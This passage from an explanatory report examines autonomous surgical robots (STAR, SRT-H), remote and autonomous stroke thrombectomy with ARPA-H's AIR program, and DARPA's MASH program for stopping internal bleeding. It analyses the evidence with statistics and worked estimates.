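On the phantoms, STAR needed 20 corrections in 118 stitches, so it got 83 percent right on the first try. In the live pigs, it needed 29 in 86, and the figure fell to 66 percent. The causes included differences in size between the pigs, swollen tissue that didn't always fit into the tool's jaw, and gas that sometimes leaked out of the abdomen, none of which occur with a phantom.

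The column of extra attempts makes STAR look more independent than it was. A surgeon who misses a stitch pulls the needle out and tries again, but when STAR missed, a person had to notice and correct it. About a third of the stitches in the live pigs needed this correction.

STAR's clearest advantage was that it spaced stitches more evenly. On the phantoms, the gaps between its stitches varied by 26 percent, compared with 41 to 45 percent for the surgeons. The pig experiments didn't show the reduction in leaks that even spacing should bring. A week after surgery, the team tested how much pressure each healed join could hold, up to a limit of 1.2 pounds per square inch. The hand-sewn join and two of STAR's reached the limit, while STAR's other two failed at 0.23 and 0.12. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that STAR could match expert surgeons at preventing leaks, but five pigs are too few to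 establish that, and the results slightly favor hand sewing.

### Teaching a robot by demonstration

Engineers wrote the steps of an anastomosis into STAR's software, so the robot could perform only that procedure. SRT-H uses imitation learning, in which a robot learns to copy recorded demonstrations by people. In principle, SRT-H's software could learn another operation from another set of recordings.

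Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, chose to automate the step of a gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and artery. In the work with the teleoperated humanoid, surgeons had done the clipping by hand.

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team made the recordings. People operated a research version of the da Vinci on 34 pig gallbladders, still attached to the livers, while computers stored the video and the position of every joint. They recorded more than 18,000 short demonstrations, about 20 hours in all. They used clips that didn't lock and didn't quite close the scissors, so that they could repeat each movement on the same organ.

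SRT-H learned from demonstrations by two research assistants who had no clinical role and had been trained by a surgical resident. One of them worked on 31 of the 34 gallbladders, so the robot mostly copied one person. The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025) wrongly says that the robot learned from videos of university surgeons.

The procedure has 17 tasks but only four kinds of movement: one grasp, six clip placements, two cuts and eight returns to the starting position. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, puts three clips on the duct and cuts it, then does the same to the artery. After each clip or cut, the instrument returns to its starting position for a new clip or a change of tool.

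In more than 5,000 of the demonstrations, the research assistant started by deliberately putting an instrument in the wrong place, then showed how to recover and finish the task. A robot trained only on perfect operations has no example to copy when something goes wrong, so small errors can grow into large ones.

### Instructions in words

In robotics, a policy is a program that takes in camera images and outputs what the robot should do next. SRT-H has two policies, arranged in a hierarchy. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains how they work together.

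Every three seconds, the high-level policy processes the five latest pictures from the main camera. It outputs the next task in words, such as "place second clip on left tube." It also outputs a flag for whether the robot has gone off course and a correction, such as "move right arm to the right." The low-level policy receives the correction if the flag is on and the task if it is off. It uses that instruction, along with pictures from the main camera and two small cameras on the instruments, to generate about two seconds of arm movement.

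In one of the videos on the *SRT-H* (2025) project page, the clip applier moves toward both tubes at once. Clipping them together would be a serious error. The high-level policy turns the flag on and issues a correction, the low-level policy moves the instrument, and the high-level policy checks the new images. Once the applier is around only one tube, the high-level policy turns the flag off and the clipping continues. In other videos, the robot recovers in the same way after the applier overshoots or the grasper misses the gallbladder. According to ZME Science, the robot corrected itself about six times per gallbladder.

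The high-level policy identified the right task 97 percent of the time and set the flag correctly 95 percent of the time, but it chose the right correction from 18 options only 70 percent of the time. A wrong correction does little harm while an instrument is still approaching the tissue, because another follows three seconds later, but there may not be time for another just before the scissors close.

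Because the robot uses words, a supervising surgeon can read what it is about to do and correct it by voice.

Kim and colleagues ran an ablation study, removing parts of the design one at a time to find out which mattered. They tested the robot without corrective instructions, without the cameras on the instruments, without the extra training that refined its instructions while it was running, and with a single policy in place of the two. For each version they measured success rate, time taken and ability to recover from mistakes. They found that splitting the work between two policies improved recovery.

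### Eight gallbladders

SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on each of eight test gallbladders it had not seen in training. Kim and colleagues say that it worked "fully autonomously without human intervention." It did make the movements without human help, but it chose its next task from a fixed sequence, within one phase of one operation that people had set up. This puts it somewhere between Levels 2 and 4 on the six-level scale.

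People loaded every clip and swapped the clip applier for the scissors while the robot paused automatically. A machine could probably do this, since the Trauma Pod changed its own instruments in the 2000s. It would be harder to automate the work people did before the robot started, when they separated the duct and the artery from the surrounding tissue until both were plainly visible. In a patient, the surgeon does this while still working out which tube is which.

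The team also made the training recordings under favorable conditions. They left out about one gallbladder in ten because the duct and artery crossed or branched unusually. They clamped the duct so that no bile ran out, propped the tissue on a custom rack, and used a third robot arm to hold the gallbladder upright. The camera didn't move. The team presumably prepared the eight test gallbladders in much the same way.

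SRT-H was about 41 percent slower than an expert surgeon, although its movements were shorter and smoother. The team altered the instruments so that they made the same movements without clipping or cutting, which let the surgeon and the robot work on the same tissue. The figure therefore covers reaching and aiming. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* calls the comparison preliminary.

Krieger told The Robot Report that STAR was like a car on a carefully mapped route, whereas SRT-H was like one that can navigate "any road, in any condition." The team changed the instruments' starting positions and colored the tissue with a blood-like red dye that had not appeared in SRT-H's training, and the robot still did well. But the dye only changed the tissue's color and, unlike blood from an active bleed, didn't well up again after suction.

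### What eight successes can show

SRT-H's success on all eight gallbladders is only weak evidence that it rarely fails. If it failed on 10 percent of gallbladders like these, it would still have a 43 percent chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding on eight in a row.

Statisticians usually set the upper limit on a failure rate, p, at the value that would give a perfect score 5 percent of the time. For eight trials, solving (1 − p)⁸ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 0.31. Eight successes out of eight are therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

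By the same equation, ruling out a failure rate of p takes at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) successes in a row. For a failure rate of 1 percent, this comes to 298.1, so the robot would need 299.

| Successes in a row, with no failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The second row applies to the 32 remote operations in the Chinese randomized trial. With more than about 30 successes, dividing three by the number of successes gives nearly the same answer. A robot that failed once would need 473 attempts to show a failure rate below 1 percent, instead of 299 with no failures.

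Counting each task separately leaves the upper limit on SRT-H's failure rate for the whole procedure unchanged. The robot did 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders, and 136 successes would put the limit at 2.2 percent per task. A robot that fails 2.2 percent of tasks will fail at least once in about 31 percent of 17-task procedures.

A robot is more likely to fail during a longer operation. If each task succeeds 99 percent of the time and failures are independent, the robot will complete 17 tasks in a row 84 percent of the time, but 100 tasks only 37 percent of the time. SRT-H's designers therefore put much of their effort into recovery from mistakes.

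These limits also apply only if the next case resembles the earlier ones. Even 299 successes on prepared pig gallbladders would provide little evidence of how the robot would perform on a gallbladder that nobody had dissected beforehand, and almost none of how it would perform on a torn liver.

### From removed organs to living animals

The most direct successor to this work on a living animal is *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, September 2026), in which a robot was taught to remove a rabbit's appendix. The researchers attached small sensors to ordinary hand-held keyhole instruments and recorded a surgeon operating on four live rabbits. This gave them 849 usable demonstrations, most of them rehearsals with no current in the cutting instrument. Two general-purpose robot arms then operated on four other live rabbits, this time with the current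 available.

The robot completed three of the four operations. A surgeon supervised and pressed a key to tell it which phase came next: approach with the grasper, lift, approach with the cutting instrument, or cut. The team had written software to recognize the phases from the video, but it failed with the camera they used in these operations. The robot could not turn on the cutting current unless an operator had enabled it.

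One failure in four attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 75 percent. The experiment shows that a robot can learn to cut living tissue by imitation, but not how reliably it can do so. It also gives a reason to be careful with results from removed organs, because Yee and colleagues also recorded hundreds of demonstrations on dead rabbits, and training the robot on those first changed none of its decisions in live ones.

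Small technical faults could have large effects. An early version of the sensor reported the instrument's depth about a third of a second late. In simulation, the robot lifted the appendix in 81 percent of attempts when the software corrected for such delays, and in 19 percent when it didn't.

In other live-animal tests, robots have done an assistant's job. In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026), Mazza and colleagues had a robot reach for, grasp and stretch a pig's bowel while a surgeon worked with another instrument. Yee and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Long and colleagues trained a robot in simulation, then had it hold back tissue, pick up gauze and place clips in a live animal. Holding tissue and handling gauze would both be useful in a wounded abdomen, though picking up gauze is much simpler than packing a bleeding liver with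 it.

### More recordings and larger models

Recordings that pair surgical video with the robot's exact movements are scarce, because hospitals have to protect patients' privacy and manufacturers rarely give researchers access to the data. To address this shortage, Nelson and colleagues pooled 780 hours of recordings from more than 50 institutions, covering 20 kinds of robot, including the da Vinci and MIRA. They used the recordings to train GR00T-H, a general model for medical robots.

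In a standard sewing test, GR00T-H completed the task in 25 percent of trials, while every other model tested scored zero. On a longer sequence of 29 steps on tissue removed from animals, it succeeded at an average of 64 percent of the steps. A robot at that level would almost never get through all 29 without help. Nelson and colleagues call current surgical models fragile and say the models fail when a procedure differs from their training data.

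SRT-H's narrower task helps explain its perfect score despite this. SRT-H had about 20 hours of practice material for a single phase of one operation, and a clip is easier to handle than a needle with a loose thread. A robot with one narrow skill can be far more reliable than a general one, but it is useful only when the patient needs that skill.

Surgical video without movement data is much easier to get. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses software to estimate from such video how the instruments moved, with errors of about 6 to 10 millimeters, and combines these rough estimates with exact recordings from phantoms. Robots trained on both did substantially better on real tissue than robots trained on phantoms alone, which tend to fail when the background or the look of the tissue changes. The tests also included gallbladders whose duct and artery had swapped sides or were not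 fully exposed. SRT-H's training recordings had excluded unusual anatomy. In *SurgVIL*, however, the robot only had to cut a tube that was already clipped.

In *Surgical WAM*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on video to predict what the camera would show next, then trained it to move the instruments. This raised its average success rate on four simulated tasks from 63.5 to 77.8 percent.

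Nearly all this work concerns keyhole surgery, whereas a damage control surgeon opens the abdomen. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, trained an inexpensive robot arm to catch the loose thread after each stitch and hold it tight, as a human assistant does. On a silicone pad, four models caught the thread in 50 to 75 percent of attempts. Most misses came from errors in estimating the distance to the thread. The best model and a surgeon together completed 92 percent of the stitches.

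A contest in London in June 2026 suggests what the field still found difficult. The MRC-Hamlyn Workshop's *International Challenge on Surgical Autonomy in Real-world Settings* (2026) required robots to carry a needle past obstacles, tie a knot, or put one clip on a vessel. Any human intervention counted as a failure, a rule under which STAR would have failed in all four of its live pigs in 2022.

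### What a bleeding abdomen adds

Of everything these robots have done, SRT-H's clipping comes closest to what the soldier with the torn liver needs. If someone had already found the torn vessel, cleared the blood away and exposed both ends, a robot like this might be able to close it. His abdomen differs from the tests in at least these ways:

- He is bleeding before the operation starts. SRT-H closed its tubes first and cut them afterward, and there was no blood in them. In the soldier, blood covers the tissue again soon after suction, and the robot would have to keep clearing it while it worked.
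- Nobody knows what the fragment has hit. STAR had markers at the ends of its seam, and SRT-H had two exposed tubes in a known place. The soldier may have holes in his liver, bowel and diaphragm, and the worst bleeding may come from somewhere behind them.
- Torn tissue matches no demonstration. The 34 gallbladders were alike because the team had picked them that way, but no two fragments leave the same wound. Recording enough varied injuries is difficult, and DARPA needs a plan for it in its own program on internal bleeding.
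- He has very little time. STAR took an average of 62 minutes to join one piece of bowel in a live pig, about twice as long as a whole damage control operation should last.
- Much of the work takes force and reach, whereas these robots made small movements in a space the size of a fist.
- He can get worse during the operation. A removed gallbladder has no blood pressure, so SRT-H never had to consider whether to stop, hurry or leave something unfinished.
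- He may have no one to correct the robot. In the live pigs and rabbits, someone who understood the operation was watching and could step in, and in the pigs this person had to do so for about one stitch in three.

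## Clot removal for stroke far from a specialist

Like the soldier with the torn liver, a patient with a clot blocking a large artery in the brain can be treated only within hours, and most hospitals have nobody who can do it. The stroke should be easier for a robot to treat, because a scan shows where the clot is and the instruments can reach it through the arteries.

### How thrombectomy works

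Doctors call the removal of such a clot thrombectomy. *Reinforcement learning for safe autonomous two-device navigation of cerebral vessels* describes the usual steps. The specialist enters an artery in the groin or wrist and slides in a thin, flexible guidewire and a catheter, a hollow tube that follows the wire. Watching a live X-ray, she steers them up to the internal carotid artery, which runs through the neck to the brain. She leaves the catheter there as a stable base and passes a much finer wire and tube through it to the clot. Finally, she swaps the fine wire for a stent retriever, a small mesh tube that catches the clot so she can pull it out. Some specialists use suction instead, or as well.

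*A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics* (Robertshaw, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) notes that the benefit of clot removal falls off markedly about 7.3 hours after the stroke begins, though some patients still benefit up to 24 hours. Among the main complications it lists, the instruments pierce an artery in about 1 percent of procedures and tear the lining of one in 2 percent. In 9 percent, a piece of clot breaks off and travels farther into the brain.

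A specialist working from the groin can only slide or turn a wire or catheter, so a robot needs just two movements for each instrument. The artery keeps the instruments roughly on course, and nobody has to sew anything in the brain. STAR, by contrast, had to place each stitch in bowel that moved while it worked.

Steering a catheter is still difficult. The X-ray picture is flat and shows the artery's walls only while dye flows past them. The tip can be a meter from the hand or motor that moves it, so a push may bend the wire along the way instead of advancing the tip. Pushing harder can then make the tip jump forward and pierce the artery wall.

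### From cadavers to a patient in Panama

The first stroke patients treated with robots had their specialists close by. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of robot-assisted thrombectomy in 10 patients at one Chinese center in 2023 and 2024. With such a robot, the doctor sits at a console outside the operating room, which protects the doctor from X-rays but doesn't help a patient in another town.

In August 2025, the neurosurgeon Vitor Mendes Pereira examined two patients at a Toronto hospital from another hospital six kilometers away. He steered a catheter to take pictures of their blood vessels, but didn't guide it into the brain or treat anything (Leung, 2025). A specialized team stayed with the patients.

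That November, Iris Grunwald removed a clot from a human cadaver while she was in another room or building at her medical school, according to the University of Dundee's *World's first transatlantic thrombectomy heralds new era of stroke treatment* (2025). She used a robot from the Lithuanian company Sentante. Hours later, a specialist in the United States used the robot on a cadaver in Scotland with a delay of 120 milliseconds, according to NeuroNews' *Sentante announces successful completion of transatlantic remote stroke intervention*.

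Sentante then tried the robot in living subjects, apparently animals. Partway through one procedure, doctors in Europe handed control to a colleague in Florida. In NeuroNews' *Sentante conducts first remote stroke thrombectomy procedures in living subjects*, the Florida doctor says the takeover lasted less than a minute and the instruments didn't move. The handover was planned and the link was working. Even so, it suggests that a catheter is safer to leave in place for a minute than a needle halfway through a liver, although the clot keeps blocking blood flow to the brain during that time.

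The first remote thrombectomy in a stroke patient took place in Panama. The patient was Felipe Rios Mendoza, whose family rushed him to a hospital near their home outside Panama City after his right arm went limp (Kelly, 2026, *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?*).

The fullest account of what followed comes from XCath, the Houston company that makes the robot. A scan showed a clot in an artery on the left side of the patient's brain. Staff moved him to the Panama Clinic in the capital, which took about 15 minutes. He scored 21 on a stroke scale that runs from 0 to 42, indicating a severe stroke. Pereira was in a clinic in Santiago, more than 200 kilometers away, connected by a dedicated fiber line. A local neurosurgeon, Anastasio Ameijeiras Sibauste, was with the patient, as was Nicole Cancelliere, the technologist who had worked at the bedside in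 Toronto.

Pereira steered the instruments through the brain's arteries and removed the clot on the first attempt, using a stent retriever, suction and a balloon that blocked the blood flow. The procedure took less than an hour, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *Telerrobótica, clave en la lucha contra el tiempo* (2026). Blood flow returned completely. A day later the patient's score was 2, and XCath expected him to recover fully.

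This was an excellent outcome, but it is weak evidence of how the robot would work in a remote hospital. The patient was in the capital with a neurosurgeon beside him. Fred Moll, XCath's chairman, said that the patient couldn't otherwise have received treatment, but XCath doesn't say whether that neurosurgeon could have removed the clot by hand. The patient also had to change hospitals. A small hospital couldn't keep up this level of preparation all year. For a week, teams had screened patients at three major hospitals while engineers kept testing the connection, and more than 60 physicians took part.

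XCath's robot is not yet on sale anywhere. In September 2026, the company announced that the US regulator had named the robot a breakthrough device, according to Europa Press' *XCath Robotics recibe la Designación de Dispositivo Innovador de la FDA* (2026). That status can speed up the regulator's review but doesn't allow sales.

### The AIR program

Remote thrombectomy still takes a specialist's full attention. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious medical research, wants robots that can do the whole procedure without direct human input. It launched its Autonomous Interventions and Robotics (AIR) program in November 2025 and announced seven teams in August 2026, as Endovascular Today's *ARPA-H Funding Will Support Teams to Advance Robotics Stroke Interventions* (2026) reports. ARPA-H has committed up to $175.3 million over five years, and the teams must meet milestones to receive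 all of it.

Four of the teams are building robots that work inside blood vessels:

- Siemens Healthineers is adapting commercial components and X-ray imaging. Its software will combine a physical model of how the instruments move with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error.
- Philips is developing a catheter that bends as fluid moves through its channels, to use with its existing imaging equipment. The robot will learn by imitation, as SRT-H did.
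- Magnendo, a company that grew out of MIT, uses a robot to move a magnet, which steers a special guidewire. Software locates the wire by combining earlier scans with live ones.
- The University of California San Diego is making a soft robot that grows through the arteries. A tube that lengthens at its tip should rub less against the walls than one that somebody pushes from behind.

Siemens can receive up to $31.1 million and will add $5.4 million of its own, according to pharmaphorum's *$31.1m ARPA-H funding for Siemens endovascular robotics*. Philips's award is worth up to $33.7 million, according to HospiMedica's *Robotic System Aims to Expand Access to Stroke Thrombectomy* (2026).

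A fifth team, at the software company Kitware, will build a simulation for testing all four robots and make its data and software public. Harry Robertshaw, who studies these robots, said in King's College London's *King's leads global push to standardise robotics for stroke treatment* (2026) that common tests were needed because earlier studies had used tasks and models too different for their results to be compared. The remaining two teams, at Stanford and Berkeley, are making tiny robots that move through the body on their own. Stanford's is a magnetic spiral that breaks up and removes clots.

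After 24 months, the teams must show autonomous capabilities on a laboratory bench or in a biological model. After 60 months, around August 2031, they must perform entire procedures autonomously in realistic models, animals or human cadavers. A team could therefore meet the final goal without treating a patient or a live animal.

The phrase "without direct human input" could also cover treatment that a doctor orders, watches and can stop. HospiMedica describes the Philips project as remote, supervised care, which would make it supervised autonomy.

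### How well software steers a catheter now

In *Toward AI Autonomous Navigation for Mechanical Thrombectomy*, Robertshaw, Fischer and colleagues (2026) trained five programs in simulated arteries, one for each stretch of the route from the groin to the neck. A higher-level program chose which of the five to use. The robot then moved a real guidewire and catheter through a transparent model of the arteries while an overhead camera tracked the wire.

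It reached the right internal carotid artery in 80 percent of attempts but failed every time on the left, where the turn is sharper. The team deliberately set an unfair task on the left, since even an expert can't make that turn with the straight catheter they used. Still, the version trained on a single patient's arteries had completed the left-hand route in 84 percent of simulated attempts. Success in Kitware's simulation may likewise not carry over to a real artery.

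In a second experiment, reported in *Toward Safe Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Interventions using World Models*, Robertshaw, Fischer and colleagues (2026) replaced the camera with a hospital X-ray machine and used one program for all five stretches. The program learned to predict what each movement would do and planned a few steps ahead. In the phantom, which was modeled on arteries the program had already practiced on, it succeeded in 17 of 25 attempts (68 percent), each covering a single stretch. In simulated arteries that were new to it, it succeeded 58 percent of the time. The wire's tip pressed on the simulated walls with an average force of 0.15 newtons, a tenth of what the researchers consider dangerous.

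Both experiments stopped in the neck, so neither tested whether the robot could enter the brain's smaller arteries and grasp a clot. The phantoms were also rigid. Thomas Booth, the senior researcher, told King's College London that AI-assisted robotic thrombectomy isn't ready for routine use, though he expects major advances soon. In the nearer term, the King's team envisions software helping a less specialized doctor or serving as a backup if a remote specialist's connection fails.

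### Checking the 12 percent

The main argument for the program in ARPA-H's *Autonomous Interventions and Robotics* is that only 12 percent of the 335,000 Americans eligible for thrombectomy each year receive it. That would be about 40,200 people.

The figure of 335,000 looks too high. *Projections of Endovascular Therapy-Eligible Patients With Stroke for the US Population* found 2,741 ischemic strokes, the kind caused by a blocked artery, among 1,057,183 adults around Cincinnati in 2015. At that rate, the roughly 258 million American adults would have about 670,000 ischemic strokes a year, and half would have to be eligible for clot removal to reach 335,000. But a review cited in *Prevalence of large vessel occlusions in an unselected hospital-based stroke cohort* found a blocked large artery in only 30 percent of confirmed ischemic strokes. Some of those patients arrive too late or have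 too much brain damage to benefit.

Mistry and colleagues estimated that 8,659 to 17,219 Americans a year met the strict criteria, and that looser criteria would add 36,562 to 73,174. The next table compares the resulting totals with ARPA-H's figure and with a British estimate that 10 percent of stroke patients are eligible, cited by Robertshaw, Barnes and colleagues.

| Source of the estimate | Eligible Americans a year | Share treated, if 40,200 receive thrombectomy |
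|---|---|---|
| ARPA-H | 335,000 | 12% |
| Mistry and colleagues, high | 90,393 | 44% |
| British rate of 10 percent | 67,000 | 60% |
| Mistry and colleagues, low | 45,221 | 89% |

The lower estimates have problems too. Mistry and colleagues had no scans showing which patients had a blocked large artery, so they took that proportion from other studies. Their count under the strict criteria is also less than half the number of Americans who receive thrombectomy, if the figure of 40,200 is right.

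Comparing the United States with Germany avoids having to decide who is eligible. German hospitals performed thrombectomies on 22,445 patients in 2023, or 9.05 percent of those with ischemic strokes, according to *Trends of Major Cerebrovascular Procedures After Mechanical Thrombectomy Implementation*. The American figures work out to about 6 percent. At the German rate, about 20,000 more Americans would receive thrombectomy each year. This suggests a real shortage, but the 12 percent figure probably exaggerates it greatly.

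### Transfer or treatment by a local robot

Suppose a woman has a stroke in a town two hours by ambulance from the nearest thrombectomy center. The local hospital has scanned her and found the clot. It can send her to the center, or a remote specialist can treat her with a robot in town. The times in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how the comparison works.

| Step after the scan | Transfer | Local robot |
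|---|---|---|
| Arrange the ambulance, or call in staff and set up the robot | 30 min | 45 min |
| Travel | 120 min | 0 |
| Assess and prepare her | 20 min | 20 min |
| Remove the clot | 40 min | 60 min |
| Total | 210 min | 125 min |

The robot gets more time for the last step because, in simulations at UCLA Health, it restored blood flow as often as a doctor working by hand but a little more slowly. She would still get treatment 85 minutes sooner. ARPA-H says that each 10 minutes of delay adds 39 days of disability and about $10,000 in healthcare costs, so the robot would spare her about 330 days of disability and save about $85,000. These are averages, and her result could be very different.

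She would also be more likely to get treated at all. Robertshaw, Barnes and colleagues cite an American study in which the chance of thrombectomy fell by 1 percent for each minute of transfer beyond an hour. If that decline compounds, a two-hour transfer cuts her chance by about 45 percent, since 0.99⁶⁰ is roughly 0.55.

If the robot fails, she still has to make the journey, and the clot comes out after 335 minutes. With a failure rate of p, the average time is 125 + 210p minutes, which is less than 210 as long as p is below about 40 percent. But this assumes a failed attempt only causes delay. If the wire pierces an artery in her brain, she may need a neurosurgeon, and the nearest one could be two hours away.

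With these numbers, transfer is faster than using the robot if the center is less than 35 minutes away, or if staff need more than 130 minutes to get to the hospital at night and set the robot up.

The local hospital would need most of a thrombectomy team even with a perfect robot:

- a CT scanner and someone who can recognize the blocked artery, which she needs before a transfer too
- a room with live X-ray imaging for blood vessels
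- a physician to open the artery in her groin or wrist and close it afterward
- a technologist to load the robot and change its wires and catheters
- people to give sedation or anesthesia, watch her blood pressure and care for her after the procedure

A hospital that already treats heart attacks with catheters has much of this, so it would be a sensible place to start. Other places lack more of it. Robertshaw, Barnes and colleagues report that 31.2 percent of Americans live in a county without access to an interventional radiologist, a doctor who does this kind of catheter work.

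An autonomous robot of the kind ARPA-H wants could replace the specialist at the other end of the link, who might be asleep or busy with another patient, but it wouldn't replace any of the local staff. The patient representatives who worked with Robertshaw, Barnes and colleagues asked what backup would be acceptable in a remote place if something went wrong. The researchers left that question for later work.

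## DARPA's plan to stop internal bleeding without a surgeon

A stroke robot starts with a scan that shows where the clot is, but a robot treating a soldier who is bleeding into his abdomen would have to find the bleeding first. DARPA has asked teams to build such a system through its Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage (MASH) program. The system must determine whether the soldier is bleeding, find the torn vessel or organ, reach it and stop the bleeding for at least 48 hours, with no surgeon present or connected remotely. Surgeons would do the proper repair once the soldier reached a hospital.

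Willis, an Air Force physician, manages the program. His September 2025 call for proposals offers about $32.4 million for 36 months of work, and DARPA expects to split the money among several teams. ARPA-H has committed more than five times as much to its stroke robots, which probably address an easier problem.

It isn't publicly clear who won the money. The program's web page, DARPA's *MASH* (2025), named no winning teams in June 2026. NextGen Defense reported that the first phase would start in summer 2026. If it did, the final tests would take place around the middle of 2029.

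### What the medic may do

MASH is meant for Role 1, so the only person certain to be with the soldier is a medic. The medic decides that the soldier might be bleeding internally, and can tell the system where the wound is and what caused it. The medic then puts the robot in place, changes its instruments, moves a handheld sensor over the skin if the system needs one, and gives blood.

Willis requires the software to decide where the bleeding is, whether to treat it and how. He rules out any proposal that leaves these decisions to the medic, has the medic stop the bleeding by hand, or aims for less than Level 5 autonomy. The software may tell the medic what to do, and DARPA's *Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage (MASH) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes medics as "skilled personnel who can follow instructions." This reverses the roles in teleoperation, since the machine would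 make the decisions and a person would carry out some of the movements.

The teams may also assume that somebody has already put a tube through the abdominal wall or into a blood vessel to open a way into the body. DARPA won't fund work on how to do this, although a separate government study will examine what equipment and training a medic would need. The step is difficult, and surgeons did it in the San Diego pigs, which were stable and had uninjured abdomens. A medic would be pushing a sharp instrument toward swollen bowel and pooled blood in a patient who might be in shock. DARPA's list of the medic's tasks doesn't mention anesthesia. DARPA also doesn't expect medics to be able to perform open surgery, so nobody at the post could open the abdomen if the robot failed.

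Once the robot has stopped the bleeding, the medic may occasionally check on the patient and adjust a device the robot has left in the patient's body. Willis excludes methods that need continuous monitoring and prefers a single procedure that needs hardly any. This seems sensible, because a medic at a forward post may have several other casualties to treat.

### How to find a bleed without seeing it

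Willis's briefing divides the work into four steps: detecting that the patient is losing blood, locating the source, reaching it and stopping the bleeding. He considers today's sensors good enough for the first step and today's procedures good enough for the last. Most of the new work is in locating the source and reaching it.

The program is based on the idea that a robot can find a bleed without seeing it. When blood escapes through a hole in an artery, the pressure and flow near the hole change, and blood pools outside the vessel. A sensor inside the artery could measure the pressure, and ultrasound or X-rays could show the pool. Medics can already detect blood in the torso with a handheld ultrasound device, but they can't tell which vessel it came from.

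To locate the source of the bleeding, the software would have to infer the size and position of a hole from the pressure that sensors record elsewhere in the vessels. A computer can calculate the pressure that a known hole should produce, so one solution is to simulate many holes in advance and train software to recognize the pattern each one produces. This could fail if two different holes produce nearly the same pattern, or if shock narrows the patient's arteries and changes the pressure everywhere. Willis cites an experiment by Arshad and colleagues on locating injuries to the aorta in pigs from inside the vessel. The aorta is the body's largest artery, so injuries to smaller vessels should be harder to locate.

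The robot can then reach the bleed through the blood vessels, as in a thrombectomy, or through small holes in the abdomen. DARPA expects the main difficulty in the vessels to be interpreting the signals quickly. In the abdomen, it expects the difficulty to be moving safely among soft organs that the injury may have pushed out of place. Neither problem is close to being solved. In the King's College London team's tests, the robot steering a catheter through a phantom failed in about a third of attempts, and each attempt covered only one section of the route.

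To stop the bleeding, the robot might plug the vessel from inside, tie it off, seal it with heat or apply a material that helps blood clot. The route it takes to the wound limits which treatments it can use. In the soldier with the torn liver, a plug in an artery would not stop bleeding from torn veins.

The robot may begin with a quick, crude measure, such as a balloon that partly blocks the aorta, to save blood while it looks for the exact source of the bleeding. It can't leave the aorta fully blocked for 48 hours, because the organs below the blockage would die, and Willis puts the limit at less than 90 minutes. After treating one bleed, the robot may check whether that bleed has restarted and look for others.

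### The slowest leak that matters

Willis gives 0.012 milliliters per second as a rate of bleeding that kills within 48 hours. At that rate, the patient would lose 2,074 milliliters in 48 hours, or 41 percent of five liters. That is close to the two liters Willis counts as lethal. He also correctly says that two liters of blood would form a ball 15.6 centimeters across.

The arithmetic is correct, but it is less certain that such a leak would be lethal. Over several hours, the body draws fluid from its tissues into the bloodstream, so a person may survive losing two liters over two days even though the same loss in an hour would kill him. Bleeding also seldom stays constant, because it slows as blood pressure falls or a clot forms, and may start again when someone gives the patient fluids. The figure is more useful for setting the slowest leak the system should be able to find than for predicting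 when a particular patient will die.

A leak that slow would be very hard to detect, because it would add only 43 milliliters, about three tablespoons, to the pool during an hour's search. At the other extreme, Willis excludes injuries that kill in less than 30 minutes. Losing two liters in half an hour works out to 1.1 milliliters per second, so the system must handle some leaks that are almost 100 times faster than others.

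### Training with about 100 pigs

DARPA has no recordings of trauma surgery to give the teams, and it won't let them collect new ones from patients. Willis's briefing sets the number of live pigs at about 100. He divides the area into seven zones with at least three regions each and allows two procedures per region, which makes at least 42 procedures to learn. That leaves between two and three pigs per procedure, without accounting for wounds of different sizes and severity. By comparison, SRT-H's developers used 34 gallbladders to teach their robot one phase of one operation.

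Willis expects the teams to make up the difference by combining several methods:

| Method | What it involves | Claimed benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer learning | Reusing software trained on other organs or tasks | 3 to 5 times |
| Imitation learning | Copying demonstrations, with extra practice at recovering from mistakes | 5 to 10 times |
| Simulation | Generating a million or more varied movements on a computer | 100 times |
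| Phantoms and ex vivo organs | Repeating a procedure on many different injuries | 10 to 100 times |
| Altered recordings | Rotating, mirroring or recoloring images | 10 to 100 times |

He says that together they reduce the training needed by a factor of 150,000 to 50 million. He seems to have got this range by multiplying the figures in the table, since the product of the low figures is exactly 150,000 and that of the high ones is exactly 50 million.

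Multiplying assumes that each method helps as much in combination as it does alone, which is unlikely. Simulation and altered recordings both add variety, for example, so a team with plenty of one will gain less from the other. Mirroring an image may help a robot learn to handle tissue, but it also puts the liver on the wrong side of the body. When Yee and colleagues trained their robot on dead rabbits first, the training did not change its decisions in live ones. The real savings could still be large, but there is little reason to trust the combined figure.

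Willis seems aware of the risk. By month 8, each team must measure how much training data it lacks and present a plan for closing the gap. He also rejects software that can't account for the physics of movement, obstacles and blood flow, so a robot that only copied demonstrations might not qualify. The teams must also prepare for patients whose blood vessels branch unusually.

### What the teams have to achieve

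The government plans to test each team's system on large animals in Bethesda, Maryland, in month 22 and again in month 35. Its testers will take CT scans before, during and after the robot's work, but won't show them to the teams.

| Task | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Detect bleeding | More than 90% of positive results and more than 90% of negative results correct | More than 95% of each correct |
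| Locate it | Right vessel or organ more than 90% of the time, and position accurate to 1 cm | No separate target |
| Search the abdomen | Within 1 hour | No separate target |
| Reach the site | Instrument moved to all key regions within 1 hour | No separate target |
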